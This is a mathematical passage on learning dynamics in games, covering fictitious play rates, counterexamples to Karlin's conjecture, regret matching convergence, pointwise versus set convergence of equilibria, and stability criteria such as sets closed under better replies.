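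For any finite game in which all players receive the same payoff $U$, take $V=-U$ and let $\Lambda$ be the set of equilibria. At an equilibrium every player is indifferent among the actions they use, so $U$ has zero gradient along the face of the state space that those actions span. Since there are finitely many faces, applying Sard's theorem to the interior of each shows that the values of $U$ at equilibria contain no interval. Fictitious play therefore approaches a connected set of equilibria on which $U$ is constant. The same holds for potential games. Monderer and Shapley had proved convergence in finite games in 1996. The proof by Benaïm and colleagues also covers the more general games with a concave common payoff, if the values of $U$ at equilibria contain no interval.

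Guarantees of speed are weak for fictitious play because its continuous time grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In the coordination game, the earlier bound of 0.02 on the average possible gain holds over 100 units of time, or about $10^{43}$ rounds of fictitious play. This is only an upper bound, and from most starting points play gets close to equilibrium much sooner. But *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), a study of variants of fictitious play, recalls that convergence in potential games can be exponentially slow in the worst case.

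### Zero-sum games and Karlin's conjecture

In zero-sum games the total possible gain $V$ falls like $e^{-t}$ under the best-response dynamic, so the set of equilibria is the global attractor. Limit sets of fictitious play are invariant and therefore lie in this set. This recovers Julia Robinson's 1951 theorem that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria in every zero-sum game.

Since $n$ rounds correspond to $\log n$ units of time, $e^{-t}$ becomes $1/n$. Christopher Harris proved this rate for continuous-time fictitious play in 1998, but convergence is slower when play proceeds in rounds. Suppose both players begin Rock-Paper-Scissors with Rock and stay with their current action when there is a tie. They always choose the same action, and $V$ after $n$ rounds is $2/n$ times the highest total payoff any action would have earned so far. While the players repeat an action, that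 action's total stays constant because the action ties with itself. When the next action overtakes it, the highest total rises by 1. In continuous time, the players would switch as soon as the totals were equal, so the highest total would never rise.

The runs of Rock, Paper, Scissors, Rock and so on last 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 rounds, each new run three rounds longer than the last after the start. After $K$ switches the highest total is $K$ and about $1.5K^2$ rounds have passed, so $V$ is about $1.63/\sqrt n$:

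| Rounds | $V$ in fictitious play | $V$ in continuous time from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0164 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00163 | 0.000002 |

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate $n^{-1/2}$ holds in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof gives a far weaker general bound. With ten actions per player, it is $n^{-1/18}$, so halving $V$ may take 262,144 times as many rounds.

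The conjecture is false, but the first counterexample depended on how ties were broken. In *A Counter-example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Pan and Daskalakis took the identity matrix with $n$ actions as the row player's payoffs and broke each tie to delay convergence, which slowed the rate to $t^{-1/n}$ after $t$ rounds. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the same game converges at Karlin's rate, as do all games with a positive diagonal matrix. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves the same rate for a class of generalised Rock-Paper-Scissors games, provided both players start alike. These results left open whether the conjecture holds without adversarial tie-breaking.

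Fictitious play can converge more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$ even when no ties occur after the first round. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs such a game, with ten actions per player, in which convergence is no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) proves that the rate can be slower still. For every integer $k\ge2$ it gives a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which $V$ shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, so the rate is $t^{-1/4}$ with 20 actions and $t^{-1/8}$ with 76. After a prescribed first move, each player has exactly one best reply in every round, so the tie-breaking rule does not affect the result. A computer has checked the proof in Lean.

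The construction extends Rock-Paper-Scissors so that runs grow faster. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the length of the $q$th cycle and the highest total payoff are both proportional to $q$. In the game of order $k$ both grow like $q^{k-1}$, so $q$ cycles take about $q^k$ rounds and $V$ is of order $1/q=t^{-1/k}$. The game of the next order consists of the old game and $2k+3$ new actions. One of the new actions becomes the best reply when a long stretch of play in the old game ends. The others then restore the relative totals of the old actions at a higher level, and another long stretch begins.

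So no single exponent works for all zero-sum games. In logarithmic time $t$, $V$ falls exponentially in these examples, like $e^{-t/k}$, but the rate $1/k$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Nobody knows which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate, or whether convergence in games with $n$ actions and no ties can be as slow as $t^{-c/n}$ for some constant $c$, where $t$ now counts steps. That is roughly as slow as Robinson's bound permits.

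Random play can also slow convergence. In Blackwell's setting, the distance to the target set falls like $e^{-t}$ in continuous time, but the chance errors in an average over $n$ rounds are of order $n^{-1/2}$. Blackwell proved this rate for the expected distance.

### Time averages of the replicator dynamic

The limit set theorem also connects the replicator dynamic with the best-response dynamic, although their paths look different. *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009) starts from the explicit solution of the replicator equation. In this solution, the ratio of two actions' shares at time $t$ is their initial ratio times $e^{tD}$, where $D$ is the difference between their average payoffs so far. If one action's average payoff at time 100 is 0.1 below another's, the ratio of its share to the other's is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, times the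 initial ratio.

The current strategy is therefore almost a best reply to the average payoffs, and increasingly so. In a two-player game the average payoff of an action equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, because payoffs are linear in that strategy. If $X_t$ is the average state up to time $t$, then

$$\dot X_t=\frac1t\,(x_t-X_t),$$

where $x_t$ is nearly a best reply to $X_t$. This is continuous-time fictitious play with vanishing errors. The limit set of the averages is therefore internally chain transitive under the best-response dynamic, provided every action is in use at the start.

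The averages therefore approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, including those without an interior equilibrium, which the earlier argument from the conservation of $H$ did not cover. In the matching pennies cycle described earlier, the column player's average probability of heads up to time $t$ is within $0.71/t$ of one half. In any two-player game, if the averages converge to a point, that point is an equilibrium. The average probability of a strictly dominated action tends to zero, and so does its probability at time $t$.

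In single-population Rock-Paper-Scissors where losses outweigh wins, the best-response dynamic has two internally chain transitive sets, the equilibrium and the Shapley polygon. The theorem implies that the averages approach one of these sets but doesn't determine which. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed by direct calculation that it is usually the polygon.

The result does not extend in general to games with three or more players. If two opponents always choose heads at the same times, and each does so half of the time, they both play heads half of the time, whereas independent play with the same average strategies would give one quarter. A strategy that earns a good average payoff over time therefore need not do well against the opponents' average strategies, and in some three-player games the average strategies converge to a state that is not an equilibrium.

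### Steps that do not shrink

When a population of $N$ members revises strategies one member at a time, each revision moves the state by $1/N$, and this step size does not shrink over time. Roth and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*, study such processes when each member gets one chance to revise per unit of time on average. They show that, over any fixed period, the probability that the population stays within a given distance of some solution of the differential inclusion tends to one as $N$ grows.

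Not every solution describes how a finite population behaves. Some solutions of the one-population coordination game stay at the mixed equilibrium $\tfrac13$ for a while before leaving, but a population of 100 cannot be at exactly $\tfrac13$, so it moves towards one of the pure equilibria at once. A population of 300 can be at $\tfrac13$, and it stays there forever if indifferent members keep their strategies. If they switch with probabilities that depend only on the current state, a large population leaves almost immediately. In Zeeman's game, each revision moves the state parallel to an edge of the triangle. The segment between the two mixed equilibria is not parallel to any edge, so a population on it leaves it with its first move.

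The approximation also applies to other rules for choosing replies. Suppose that in the same coordination game a member who revises observes two others at random and plays the best reply to this sample. The first action is best as soon as one of the two uses it, so its share follows

$$\dot x=1-(1-x)^2-x=x(1-x).$$

Here the first action spreads from any positive share, whereas under the ordinary best-response dynamic any share below $\tfrac13$ falls to zero. It grows from 1% to 99% in about 9 units of time, and a large population closely follows this path with high probability. But if nobody uses the first action, nobody observes it, and the population stays where it is.

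Over an unlimited period, a finite population may wander away from any particular solution, so Roth and Sandholm study where it spends its time in the long run. They call a state recurrent if some solution starting from it returns arbitrarily close to it at arbitrarily late times. The Birkhoff centre is the closure of the set of recurrent states. As $N$ grows, the long-run share of time the population spends outside any neighbourhood of the Birkhoff centre tends to zero. In potential games and in contractive games, the Birkhoff centre of the best-response dynamic lies in the set of equilibria, so a large population spends almost all its time near that set.

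The Birkhoff centre can be much smaller than the chain recurrent set. For the point moving on the circle with speed $1-\cos\theta$, the Birkhoff centre contains only the rest point, while every state is chain recurrent. With the forward error, the point keeps making laps but spends nearly all its time near the rest point. Bianchi and Rios-Zertuche (2023), in *A closed-measure approach to stochastic approximation*, prove the corresponding result for steps that shrink to zero, however slowly. The share of time the process spends near the Birkhoff centre tends to one when each step is weighted by its size.

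This result holds without the condition on the values of $V$. If $V$ decreases along every solution outside a closed set $\Lambda$ and never increases along solutions that start in $\Lambda$, the Birkhoff centre lies in $\Lambda$, even if $V$ takes an interval of values there. On the circle whose upper half consists of rest points, the point keeps making laps forever, but the share of time it spends on the lower half tends to zero.

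## Approaching a set of equilibria without settling on one

Most of the theorems so far give set convergence, meaning that the distance from play to a set of equilibria goes to zero. Pointwise convergence is stronger and requires the path to have a single limit point. The two coincide if the set is one point. If the set is a continuum, a path can get ever closer to it while still moving along it, even without the errors of step-by-step learning.

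### A spiral that never comes to rest

Describe a point in the plane by its distance $r$ from the origin and its angle $\theta$, and let

$$\dot r=-(r-1)^3,\qquad \dot\theta=r-1.$$

In polar coordinates, the system $\dot r=-(r-1)^3$, $\dot\theta=r-1$ has a rest point at every point of the circle $r=1$. The path that starts at $r=2$, $\theta=0$ satisfies $r-1=(1+2t)^{-1/2}$ and $\theta=\sqrt{1+2t}-1$. Its distance to the circle goes to zero, but its angle grows without bound, so its limit set is the whole circle. If the first equation is $\dot r=-(r-1)$ instead, then $r-1=e^{-t}$ and $\theta=1-e^{-t}$, and the path converges to the point of the circle at an angle of one radian.

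| Time | Distance to circle, cubic law | Laps, cubic law | Distance to circle, linear law | Laps, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.57 | 0.000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 2.10 | 0.000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 22.35 | 0.000 | 0.16 |

The function $V=(r-1)^2$ has derivative $-2(r-1)^4$ under the cubic law and $-2(r-1)^2$ under the linear law. Both are negative off the circle, so the theorem for sets implies that the circle is an attractor under either law, regardless of how the angle changes.

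A fast decrease of $V$ does not guarantee convergence to a single equilibrium either. With $\dot r=-(r-1)$ and $\dot\theta=1/(1+|\ln|r-1||)$, the path from $r=2$ has $\theta=\ln(1+t)$ and circles forever, although $V$ falls like $e^{-2t}$. The same can happen in a game. In the zero-sum game with rows T, M and B, the total possible gain under the best-response dynamic always falls exactly like $e^{-t}$. If the row player starts with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on T, M and B, the probabilities of M and B shrink at the same rate. The column player therefore stays indifferent, and the probability of L may swing between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

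Whether the path settles on one equilibrium depends on how fast it moves along the set compared with how fast it approaches the set. Bhat and Bernstein (2003), in *Nontangency-Based Lyapunov Tests for Convergence and Stability*, study a family of such spirals. Close to the circle, with $u=|r-1|$, their equations behave like $\dot u=-u^{\alpha}$ and $|\dot\theta|=u^{\beta}$. The total angle is the integral of $u^{\beta-\alpha}$ from 0 to the starting distance, which is finite exactly when $\alpha<\beta+1$. In the borderline case $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, a path that starts at $u=1$ has $u=1/(1+t)$ and $\theta=\ln(1+t)$, so the time at which a lap ends grows by a factor of about 535 with each lap.

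In this borderline case the speed tends to zero and the integral of its square is finite, yet the path never settles. Proofs about learning often establish no more than this. Jeng and Martins recall an earlier theorem that, for a broad class of population games with memory, the population's speed and its distance to the set of equilibria both go to zero. In the traffic example with four routes, such a theorem implies that the loads on the roads even out, but not that the number of drivers on each route settles.

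### Stability point by point

*Pointwise Asymptotic Stability*, by Goebel, defines a set of equilibria as pointwise asymptotically stable if each of its points is Lyapunov stable and every solution that starts near the set converges to one of its points. Bhat and Bernstein use a corresponding property of a single equilibrium, which they call semistable if it is Lyapunov stable and every path that starts near it converges to a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, possibly a different one. Their simplest example is a particle slowed by friction, with no spring to pull it back. Under $\ddot x=-\dot x$ it comes to rest at its initial position plus its initial velocity, so every position is semistable and none is asymptotically stable. An aircraft turned by a gust behaves similarly, since its tail realigns it with the airflow but does not restore its old heading.

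Under the cubic law the circle is an attractor, but none of its points is Lyapunov stable, because paths that start arbitrarily close to any of them travel all the way round the circle. In the entry game under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, every equilibrium without entry is semistable except the one at the end of the segment, but the segment as a whole is not stable.

A compact set that is pointwise asymptotically stable is also asymptotically stable as a set. For any neighbourhood $U$ of the set, each point of the set has a smaller neighbourhood from which paths never leave $U$, and the union of these smaller neighbourhoods is a neighbourhood of the whole set. *Geometric Stability Analysis for Differential Inclusions Governed by Maximally Monotone Operators* (2025) applies pointwise asymptotic stability to differential inclusions and points out that the two kinds of stability differ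 most when the set of equilibria is unbounded. This complication does not arise in finite games, where the set of equilibria is compact.

### What forces a single limit

If the equilibria are isolated, a path in continuous time that converges to the set also converges to a single equilibrium, because its limit set is connected. In discrete time the same conclusion holds if there are finitely many equilibria and the steps shrink to zero. If the path had two limit points, we could draw a ring around one of them that separates it from the other and contains no equilibrium. The path would cross the ring infinitely often, and once its steps were shorter than the ring's width, it would land in the ring each time. The ring would then contain a limit point, which is impossible because every limit point is an equilibrium.

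A path that approaches a continuum of equilibria converges to a single one if one of its limit points $z$ is Lyapunov stable. In that case, every neighbourhood $U$ of $z$ contains a smaller neighbourhood from which no path leaves $U$. Because $z$ is a limit point, the path enters the smaller neighbourhood at some time, and it stays in $U$ from then on. This holds for every $U$, so the path converges to $z$. By LaSalle's principle, a bounded path therefore converges to a single point whenever every point of the largest invariant set with $\dot V=0$ is Lyapunov stable. *Composite Lyapunov Criteria for Stability and Convergence with Applications to Optimization Dynamics* (2025) uses this combination to prove pointwise asymptotic stability for optimisation methods. The argument covers only exact solutions. Persistent small errors can still move play along the set, as they do in the entry and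 ultimatum games.

A third condition is that the path's distance to every equilibrium never increases. If the path approaches the closed set of equilibria, it has a limit point $z$ in that set. Its distance to $z$ comes arbitrarily close to zero and never increases, so it tends to zero. The saddle $\tfrac12x^2+x(y_1+y_2)$, whose equilibria are the points $(0,c,-c)$, is an example. Half the squared distance to any of them changes at the rate

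$$x(-x-y_1-y_2)+(y_1-c)x+(y_2+c)x=-x^2.$$

Every path therefore has a single limit, and we need not know that $y_1-y_2$ is constant.

Other measures of remoteness can replace distance. For the replicator dynamic in a contractive game, let $x^*$ be any equilibrium and $D=\sum_a x_a^*\ln(x_a^*/x_a)$. Then

$$\dot D=(x-x^*)^{\top}F(x)\le(x-x^*)^{\top}F(x^*)\le0,$$

where the first inequality is the contractive condition and the second holds because $x^*$ is an equilibrium. So if a path starts with every strategy in use and has an equilibrium among its limit points, it converges to that equilibrium. This does not show that it has such a limit point, and in equal-stakes Rock-Paper-Scissors it usually has none.

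Finally, a path of finite length has a single limit, because the distance between its positions at two times is at most the length of the path between them, which goes to zero as both times grow. Bhat and Bernstein (2010), in *Arc-length-based Lyapunov tests for convergence and stability*, use this to test for convergence with a Lyapunov function $V$. If the speed is at most a constant $c$ times the rate at which $V$ falls, the length of the path is at most $c$ times the total fall of $V$.

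The result of the test depends on the choice of $V$. Under the linear law, $(r-1)^2$ fails because near the circle it falls much more slowly than the point moves. But $|r-1|$ passes, because it falls at the rate $|r-1|$ and the point's speed is $|r-1|\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt5\,|r-1|$ for $r\le2$. The path from $r=2$ is therefore no longer than 2.24 (its actual length is 1.81). Under the cubic law no function can pass, since the paths have infinite length. With a suitable $V$, the test covers every spiral in the family with $\alpha<\beta+1$. The 2003 method covered only $\alpha\le\beta$, because it requires paths to meet the circle at an angle instead of tangentially.

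The length bound also gives a set-valued Lyapunov function, which assigns to each state the disc around it of radius $\sqrt5\,|r-1|$. Since the remaining path is no longer than this radius, the disc at any later time lies inside the earlier one, and the discs shrink to a point. Goebel's *Set-valued Lyapunov functions for pointwise asymptotic stability* develops such functions. They characterise pointwise asymptotic stability much as ordinary Lyapunov functions characterise asymptotic stability.

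Stanisław Łojasiewicz used path length in 1984 to show that a path following the gradient of a real analytic function $V$ has at most one limit point. Near a point where $\nabla V=0$ and $V=V^*$, the inequality $\|\nabla V\|\ge C|V-V^*|^q$ holds for some $C>0$ and $q<1$. Along $\dot x=-\nabla V$, the function $(V-V^*)^{1-q}$ then falls at a rate of at least $(1-q)C\|\nabla V\|$. This is a constant times the speed, so the length of the path is bounded while it stays near the point. The common payoff in a finite game is a polynomial and hence analytic, but the theorem does not apply to the best-response dynamic, which does not follow the gradient. For example, when both players receive the entrant's payoff, the fight probability can oscillate forever under the best-response dynamic.

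Finite length is sufficient but not necessary for a path to converge to a single point. Under $\dot r=-r^3$, $\dot\theta=1$, every path that starts away from the origin spirals into it but has infinite length.

### Regret matching in zero-sum games

It has been an open question whether play settles under the algorithms that compute equilibria of poker. These algorithms build on Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching. In regret matching⁺, a version of this rule, each player keeps a running total of regret for each action, resets negative totals to zero after every round, and plays each action with probability proportional to its total. The players' average strategies converge to the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, but their current strategies need not. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) reports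 a run of regret matching⁺ on a 3×3 game with a unique equilibrium, in which the total possible gain $V$ was still of the order of 0.1 after 100,000 rounds.

Cai and colleagues prove convergence to a single equilibrium for two modified rules, which keep each player's totals away from zero and use a step size that depends on the payoffs. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' strategies and $R$ and $Q$ the sums of their totals, so that the totals are $Rx$ and $Qy$. If $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium, then $(Rx,Qy)$ is a rest point for every allowed $R$ and $Q$. For any equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ and any $a\ge1$, the distance from the totals to the rest point $(ax^*,ay^*)$ never increases. This is guaranteed only for rest points of this form, which have $R=Q$, so the third condition applies directly only if the path has a limit point with $R=Q$.

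In the other case, the proof uses two facts. All limit points are equally far from each of these rest points, and exchanging strategies between two equilibria of a zero-sum game gives another equilibrium. Together these imply that $R-Q$ has opposite values at any two distinct limit points. If there were three distinct limit points, $R-Q$ would have to be zero at all of them, and then the first case applies. So there are at most two limit points, and since the steps shrink to zero, there is only one.

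In the best of the first $T$ rounds, $V$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$. Restarts make convergence geometric in every round. In a zero-sum game, $V$ is at least a constant times the distance to the set of equilibria, so within a number of rounds that depends only on the game, some state is half as far from the set as the first. The players cannot observe this distance, so they restart from their current strategies when their step length falls below a threshold that halves at each restart.

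Other versions need no step size. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies two rules for players who update in turn, as most poker programs do. One rule adds half of the latest regrets to the totals when choosing the next strategy, and the other shifts the totals so that their length as a vector never falls. For the second rule, earlier theorems had established only convergence to the set of equilibria. The paper proves that play under both rules converges to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. $V$ is of order $1/T$ for the average strategies and $1/\sqrt T$ for the best of the first $T$ rounds.

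Taking turns is essential for the first rule. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a dominated fourth action, play converges to the equilibrium if the players alternate, but $V$ stays above about 0.57 in all late rounds if they update simultaneously.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, adapt this proof to a simultaneous rule in which players evaluate payoffs at a trial step before moving. Its step size is the inverse of the length of the totals. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the two players' vectors of totals, and let $(a,b)$ be any equilibrium. The proof follows the quantity

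$$P=a^{\top}R_1+b^{\top}R_2.$$

In each round the rule adds the current regrets to the totals, together with a nonnegative number that is the same for all of a player's actions, and then resets negative totals to zero. The extra number and the resetting can only raise $P$. If the players currently use $x$ and $y$, the regrets contribute

$$\big(a^{\top}Ay-x^{\top}Ay\big)+\big(x^{\top}Ay-x^{\top}Ab\big)=a^{\top}Ay-x^{\top}Ab\ge v-v=0.$$

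The players' actual payoff cancels. In the earlier game with rows T, M and B, if the row player uses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the equilibria with probabilities $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$ of L contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. So $P$ never falls, whichever equilibrium we choose.

Li and Huang also prove that the lengths $\|R_1\|$ and $\|R_2\|$ never fall and have finite limits. $P$ is therefore bounded and converges too, and so does

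$$D=\|a\|\,\|R_1\|+\|b\|\,\|R_2\|-P.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $D$ is never negative, and it is zero only if $R_1$ points in the direction of $a$ and $R_2$ in the direction of $b$. Let $(a,b)$ be the strategies at a limit point of play, which the paper shows to be an equilibrium. $D$ comes arbitrarily close to zero at late times, and since it converges, its limit is zero. The strategies therefore converge to $(a,b)$. The proof needs only that $D$ has a limit for every equilibrium, so $D$ may rise for a while, unlike the distance in the third condition.

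The authors also find the rate when the equilibrium is unique and each player uses at least two actions in it. Take the payoff matrix for the actions used in equilibrium, subtract the value of the game from every entry, and let $s$ run over the nonzero singular values of the result, each multiplied by the limiting step size. If every $s$ is below 1, the error shrinks in each round by a factor close to the largest value of

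$$\sqrt{1-s^2(1-s^2)}.$$

For $s=0.5$, the error is multiplied by 0.90 each round, so it halves about every seven rounds. For $s=0.1$, halving takes about 139 rounds. In 216 random games, the condition on $s$ held in all 184 cases whose limit the authors could determine numerically, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. But when the equilibrium is unique, converging to the set of equilibria is the same as converging to a point. For games with many equilibria, the theorem establishes convergence to a single limit but gives no rate.

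### When the difference matters

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the row player the same payoff $v$. If play approaches the set of equilibria but keeps moving along it, both players' payoffs still converge, and a program that stops at any late round returns an approximate equilibrium. With pointwise convergence, the strategies also stop changing, which matters for predicting behaviour or for a third party affected by it. Pointwise convergence also removes the need to average strategies. Cai and colleagues note that averaging is awkward when neural networks represent the strategies, because there may be no way to average their outputs.

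In other games payoffs can vary along a component. In Kohlberg and Mertens's table with rows T, B and M, the row player earns $2+\ell$ at the equilibria with T, where $\ell$ is the probability of L. If M and B start with equal shares under the best-response dynamic, the column player stays indifferent, so $\ell$ can swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, and the row player's payoff then swings between about 2.1 and 2.9. A Lyapunov function for the component guarantees only that this payoff ends up between 2 and 3.

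Under the replicator dynamic the payoff converges, but its limit depends on the initial state. If B is absent and the initial ratio of M to T is $c$, the odds $\ell/(1-\ell)$ rise by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c}$ in total. Starting from $\ell=\tfrac12$, the row population's payoff converges to 2.53 if one fifth of the population initially plays M, and to 2.69 if four fifths do.

In a zero-sum game the set of equilibria is convex, so if a path approaches the set without settling at a point, its time average also approaches the set. This can fail when the set is curved. Under the cubic law, the point approaches the circle, but its average position approaches the centre. Similarly, if the equilibria of a game form a loop, as in the six-sided example of Milionis and colleagues, the average of play that circles the loop forever may not be near any equilibrium.

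## Stable sets defined by the players' incentives

The stability proofs so far start from a law of motion and look for a function that decreases along its solutions. Sometimes the payoffs alone are enough to establish stability. If every player who leaves a set of states gets a lower payoff by leaving, any rule that moves players towards higher payoffs should bring play back. Game theorists have made this idea precise in several ways, depending on which departures must lower a player's payoff.

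### Evolutionarily stable sets

Bernhard Thomas defined evolutionarily stable sets in 1985 for a population that plays against itself. A closed set of states is evolutionarily stable if each member $x$ has a neighbourhood in which

$$x^{\top}F(y)\ge y^{\top}F(y)\quad\text{for all states }y,$$

with equality only if $y$ also belongs to the set. So $x$ earns at least as much against a nearby state as that state earns against itself. All members of such a set are Nash equilibria. In the earlier game in which strategies 1 and 2 always earn 1 and strategy 3 earns 0, the edge between 1 and 2 meets the condition, because the left side is 1 and the right side is $1-y_3$.

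Under the replicator dynamic, if $x$ belongs to an evolutionarily stable set, $\sum_a x_a\ln(x_a/y_a)$ changes at the rate $y^{\top}F(y)-x^{\top}F(y)$, which is never positive for $y$ near $x$. Every member of the set is therefore Lyapunov stable. By LaSalle's principle, nearby paths approach the set. Because a path with a Lyapunov stable limit point converges to that point, each of these paths converges to a single member, so the set is pointwise asymptotically stable.

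When several players move separately, Dieter Balkenborg and Karl Schlag use a condition that is easier to check. Every state in the set must be an equilibrium, and if one player switches to another best reply, the resulting state must also be in the set. A single state meets this condition only if it is a strict equilibrium. In the entry game, the segment without entry fails the condition at its end, $y=\tfrac12$, because entering is also a best reply there but leads out of the set. Balkenborg and Schlag proved that sets meeting the condition are asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic.

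### Closure under best and better replies

The other two criteria do not require the members to be equilibria. A selection of some actions for each player spans a face of the state space, which consists of all states in which players use only the selected actions. In 1991 Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull called such a selection closed under rational behaviour if it contains all of a player's best replies whenever the other players use only selected actions.

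Ritzberger and Weibull use a stronger condition, closure under better replies. A choice satisfies it if, at every combination of chosen actions, any player who alone switches to an action outside the choice earns strictly less. The outside action must be worse than the player's current action, even if the current action is itself a poor reply.

This game separates the three criteria:

| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ |
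|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $r_2$ | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $r_3$ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The set of states in which the row player uses $r_3$ and the column player mixes $c_3$ and $c_4$ passes every test. All of these states are equilibria, the column player's alternative best replies stay inside the set, and any other deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by 3.

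The block of $r_1,r_2$ and $c_1,c_2$ is a version of matching pennies. Its only equilibrium is the even mixture, which is not strict, so the block contains no evolutionarily stable set. It is closed under best replies, because against any mixture of $c_1$ and $c_2$ the better of $r_1$ and $r_2$ earns at least 2.5, while $r_3$ earns 2. But it is not closed under better replies, because at $(r_2,c_1)$ the row player earns 1 and would earn 2 with $r_3$.

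Whether that matters depends on the dynamic. Under the best-response dynamic, nobody near the block switches to an outside action, so the outside shares shrink like $e^{-t}$ and play spirals into the even mixture. Under the replicator dynamic, play can leave the block. Suppose 99.9% of row players use $r_2$ and the rest $r_3$, while 99.9% of column players use $c_1$ and the rest $c_3$. Then $r_3$ takes over because it earns more than $r_2$ against both columns. Once it does, $c_3$ earns 3 and $c_1$ earns 0, so play converges to $(r_3,c_3)$. The same happens if a small enough share of row players use $r_1$.

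If $r_3$ earned $\tfrac12$ against $c_1$ and $c_2$, less than the 1 a player gets for losing, the block would also be closed under better replies. Play that starts near the block would then stay near it under the replicator dynamic, but would keep cycling around the block's one equilibrium.

| Set | Evolutionarily stable | Closed under best replies | Closed under better replies |
|---|---|---|---|
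| $r_3$ with $c_3,c_4$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $r_1,r_2$ with $c_1,c_2$ | no | yes | no |
| The same block if $r_3$ earns $\tfrac12$ there | no | yes | yes |
| All states | no | yes | yes |

Ritzberger and Weibull prove that each face that is asymptotically stable under all dynamics in their class contains an essential component of equilibria, meaning that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium near the component. Boone and Mertikopoulos recall that every game has a minimal set closed under better replies. Such a set never contains a strictly dominated action, and if it is a single state, that state is a strict equilibrium.

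### The equivalence theorem for regularised learning

Boone and Mertikopoulos carry this criterion over to learning in rounds. Each player keeps a score for every action. After round $n$ the player adds an estimate $\hat v_n$ of the actions' payoffs, multiplied by a step size $\gamma_n$, and then chooses the next mixed strategy:

$$Y_{n+1}=Y_n+\gamma_n\hat v_n,\qquad X_{n+1}=\arg\max_x\Big\{\sum_a x_aY_{n+1,a}-\sum_a\theta(x_a)\Big\}.$$

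The penalty function $\theta$ discourages extreme choices. The penalty $z\ln z$ gives exponential weights, and $z^2/2$ gives the mixed strategy closest to the score vector, which is the vector's projection onto the set of mixed strategies.

Players need little information. They may see what each action would have earned against the others' mixed strategies, or only the payoff of the action they took. In the second case, a player can estimate the payoffs by dividing the received payoff by the probability of the chosen action and recording zero for the other actions. For example, if an action has payoff 3 and is chosen with probability $\tfrac14$, its estimate is 12 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 3. To keep the estimates from becoming too large, players explore at random with a probability that shrinks over time. The theorem allows systematic errors that shrink like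 a power of $1/n$ and random errors that grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The step sizes may be constant or shrink as fast as $1/n$.

If the penalty is steep, the face spanned by a choice of actions is stable and attracting if and only if the choice is closed under better replies. A steep penalty is one that keeps all probabilities positive, as $z\ln z$ does. "Stable and attracting" means that play starting close enough to the face stays near it and converges to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Such a face contains no smaller stable and attracting face if and only if the choice is minimal among those closed under better replies. The result for single states, that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, is a special case.

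Convergence depends on the sum of the step sizes so far, $\Gamma_n=\gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_n$:

| Penalty $\theta(z)$ | Bound on the distance to the face, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| $z\ln z$ (exponential weights) | $e^{-c\,\Gamma_n}$ |
| $-4\sqrt z$ | $1/(c+\Gamma_n)^2$ |
| $z^2/2$ (projection) | $1-c\,\Gamma_n$, and 0 once this is negative |

With a constant step size, exponential weights therefore converge geometrically, and projection methods reach the face after finitely many rounds. The projection penalty is not steep, so the convergence rate applies to it but the "if and only if" result does not.

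### Following the scores

The proof tracks the scores instead of the strategies. In the game above, with the payoff of $\tfrac12$ for $r_3$ and a constant step of 0.1, $r_3$ earns at least $\tfrac12$ less per round than $r_1$ and $r_2$ while the column player plays only $c_1$ and $c_2$. Its score therefore falls behind theirs by at least 0.05 per round. Under exponential weights, the ratio of its probability to theirs shrinks by a factor of at least 22,000 in 200 rounds. Under projection, $r_3$ gets probability zero as soon as its score trails by 1, which takes at most 20 rounds from level scores.

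In general, the score gap between an action outside the set and the actions inside it grows in proportion to $\Gamma_n$, while the accumulated errors grow more slowly. Late errors therefore can no longer bring the outside action back, so the steps need not shrink, whereas noisy learning needs shrinking steps to settle at a mixed strategy.

Conversely, if a choice is not closed, some player can switch to an outside action without lowering their payoff while the others keep their actions fixed. The outside action's score then does not fall relative to that of the action it replaces, so its probability does not go to zero.

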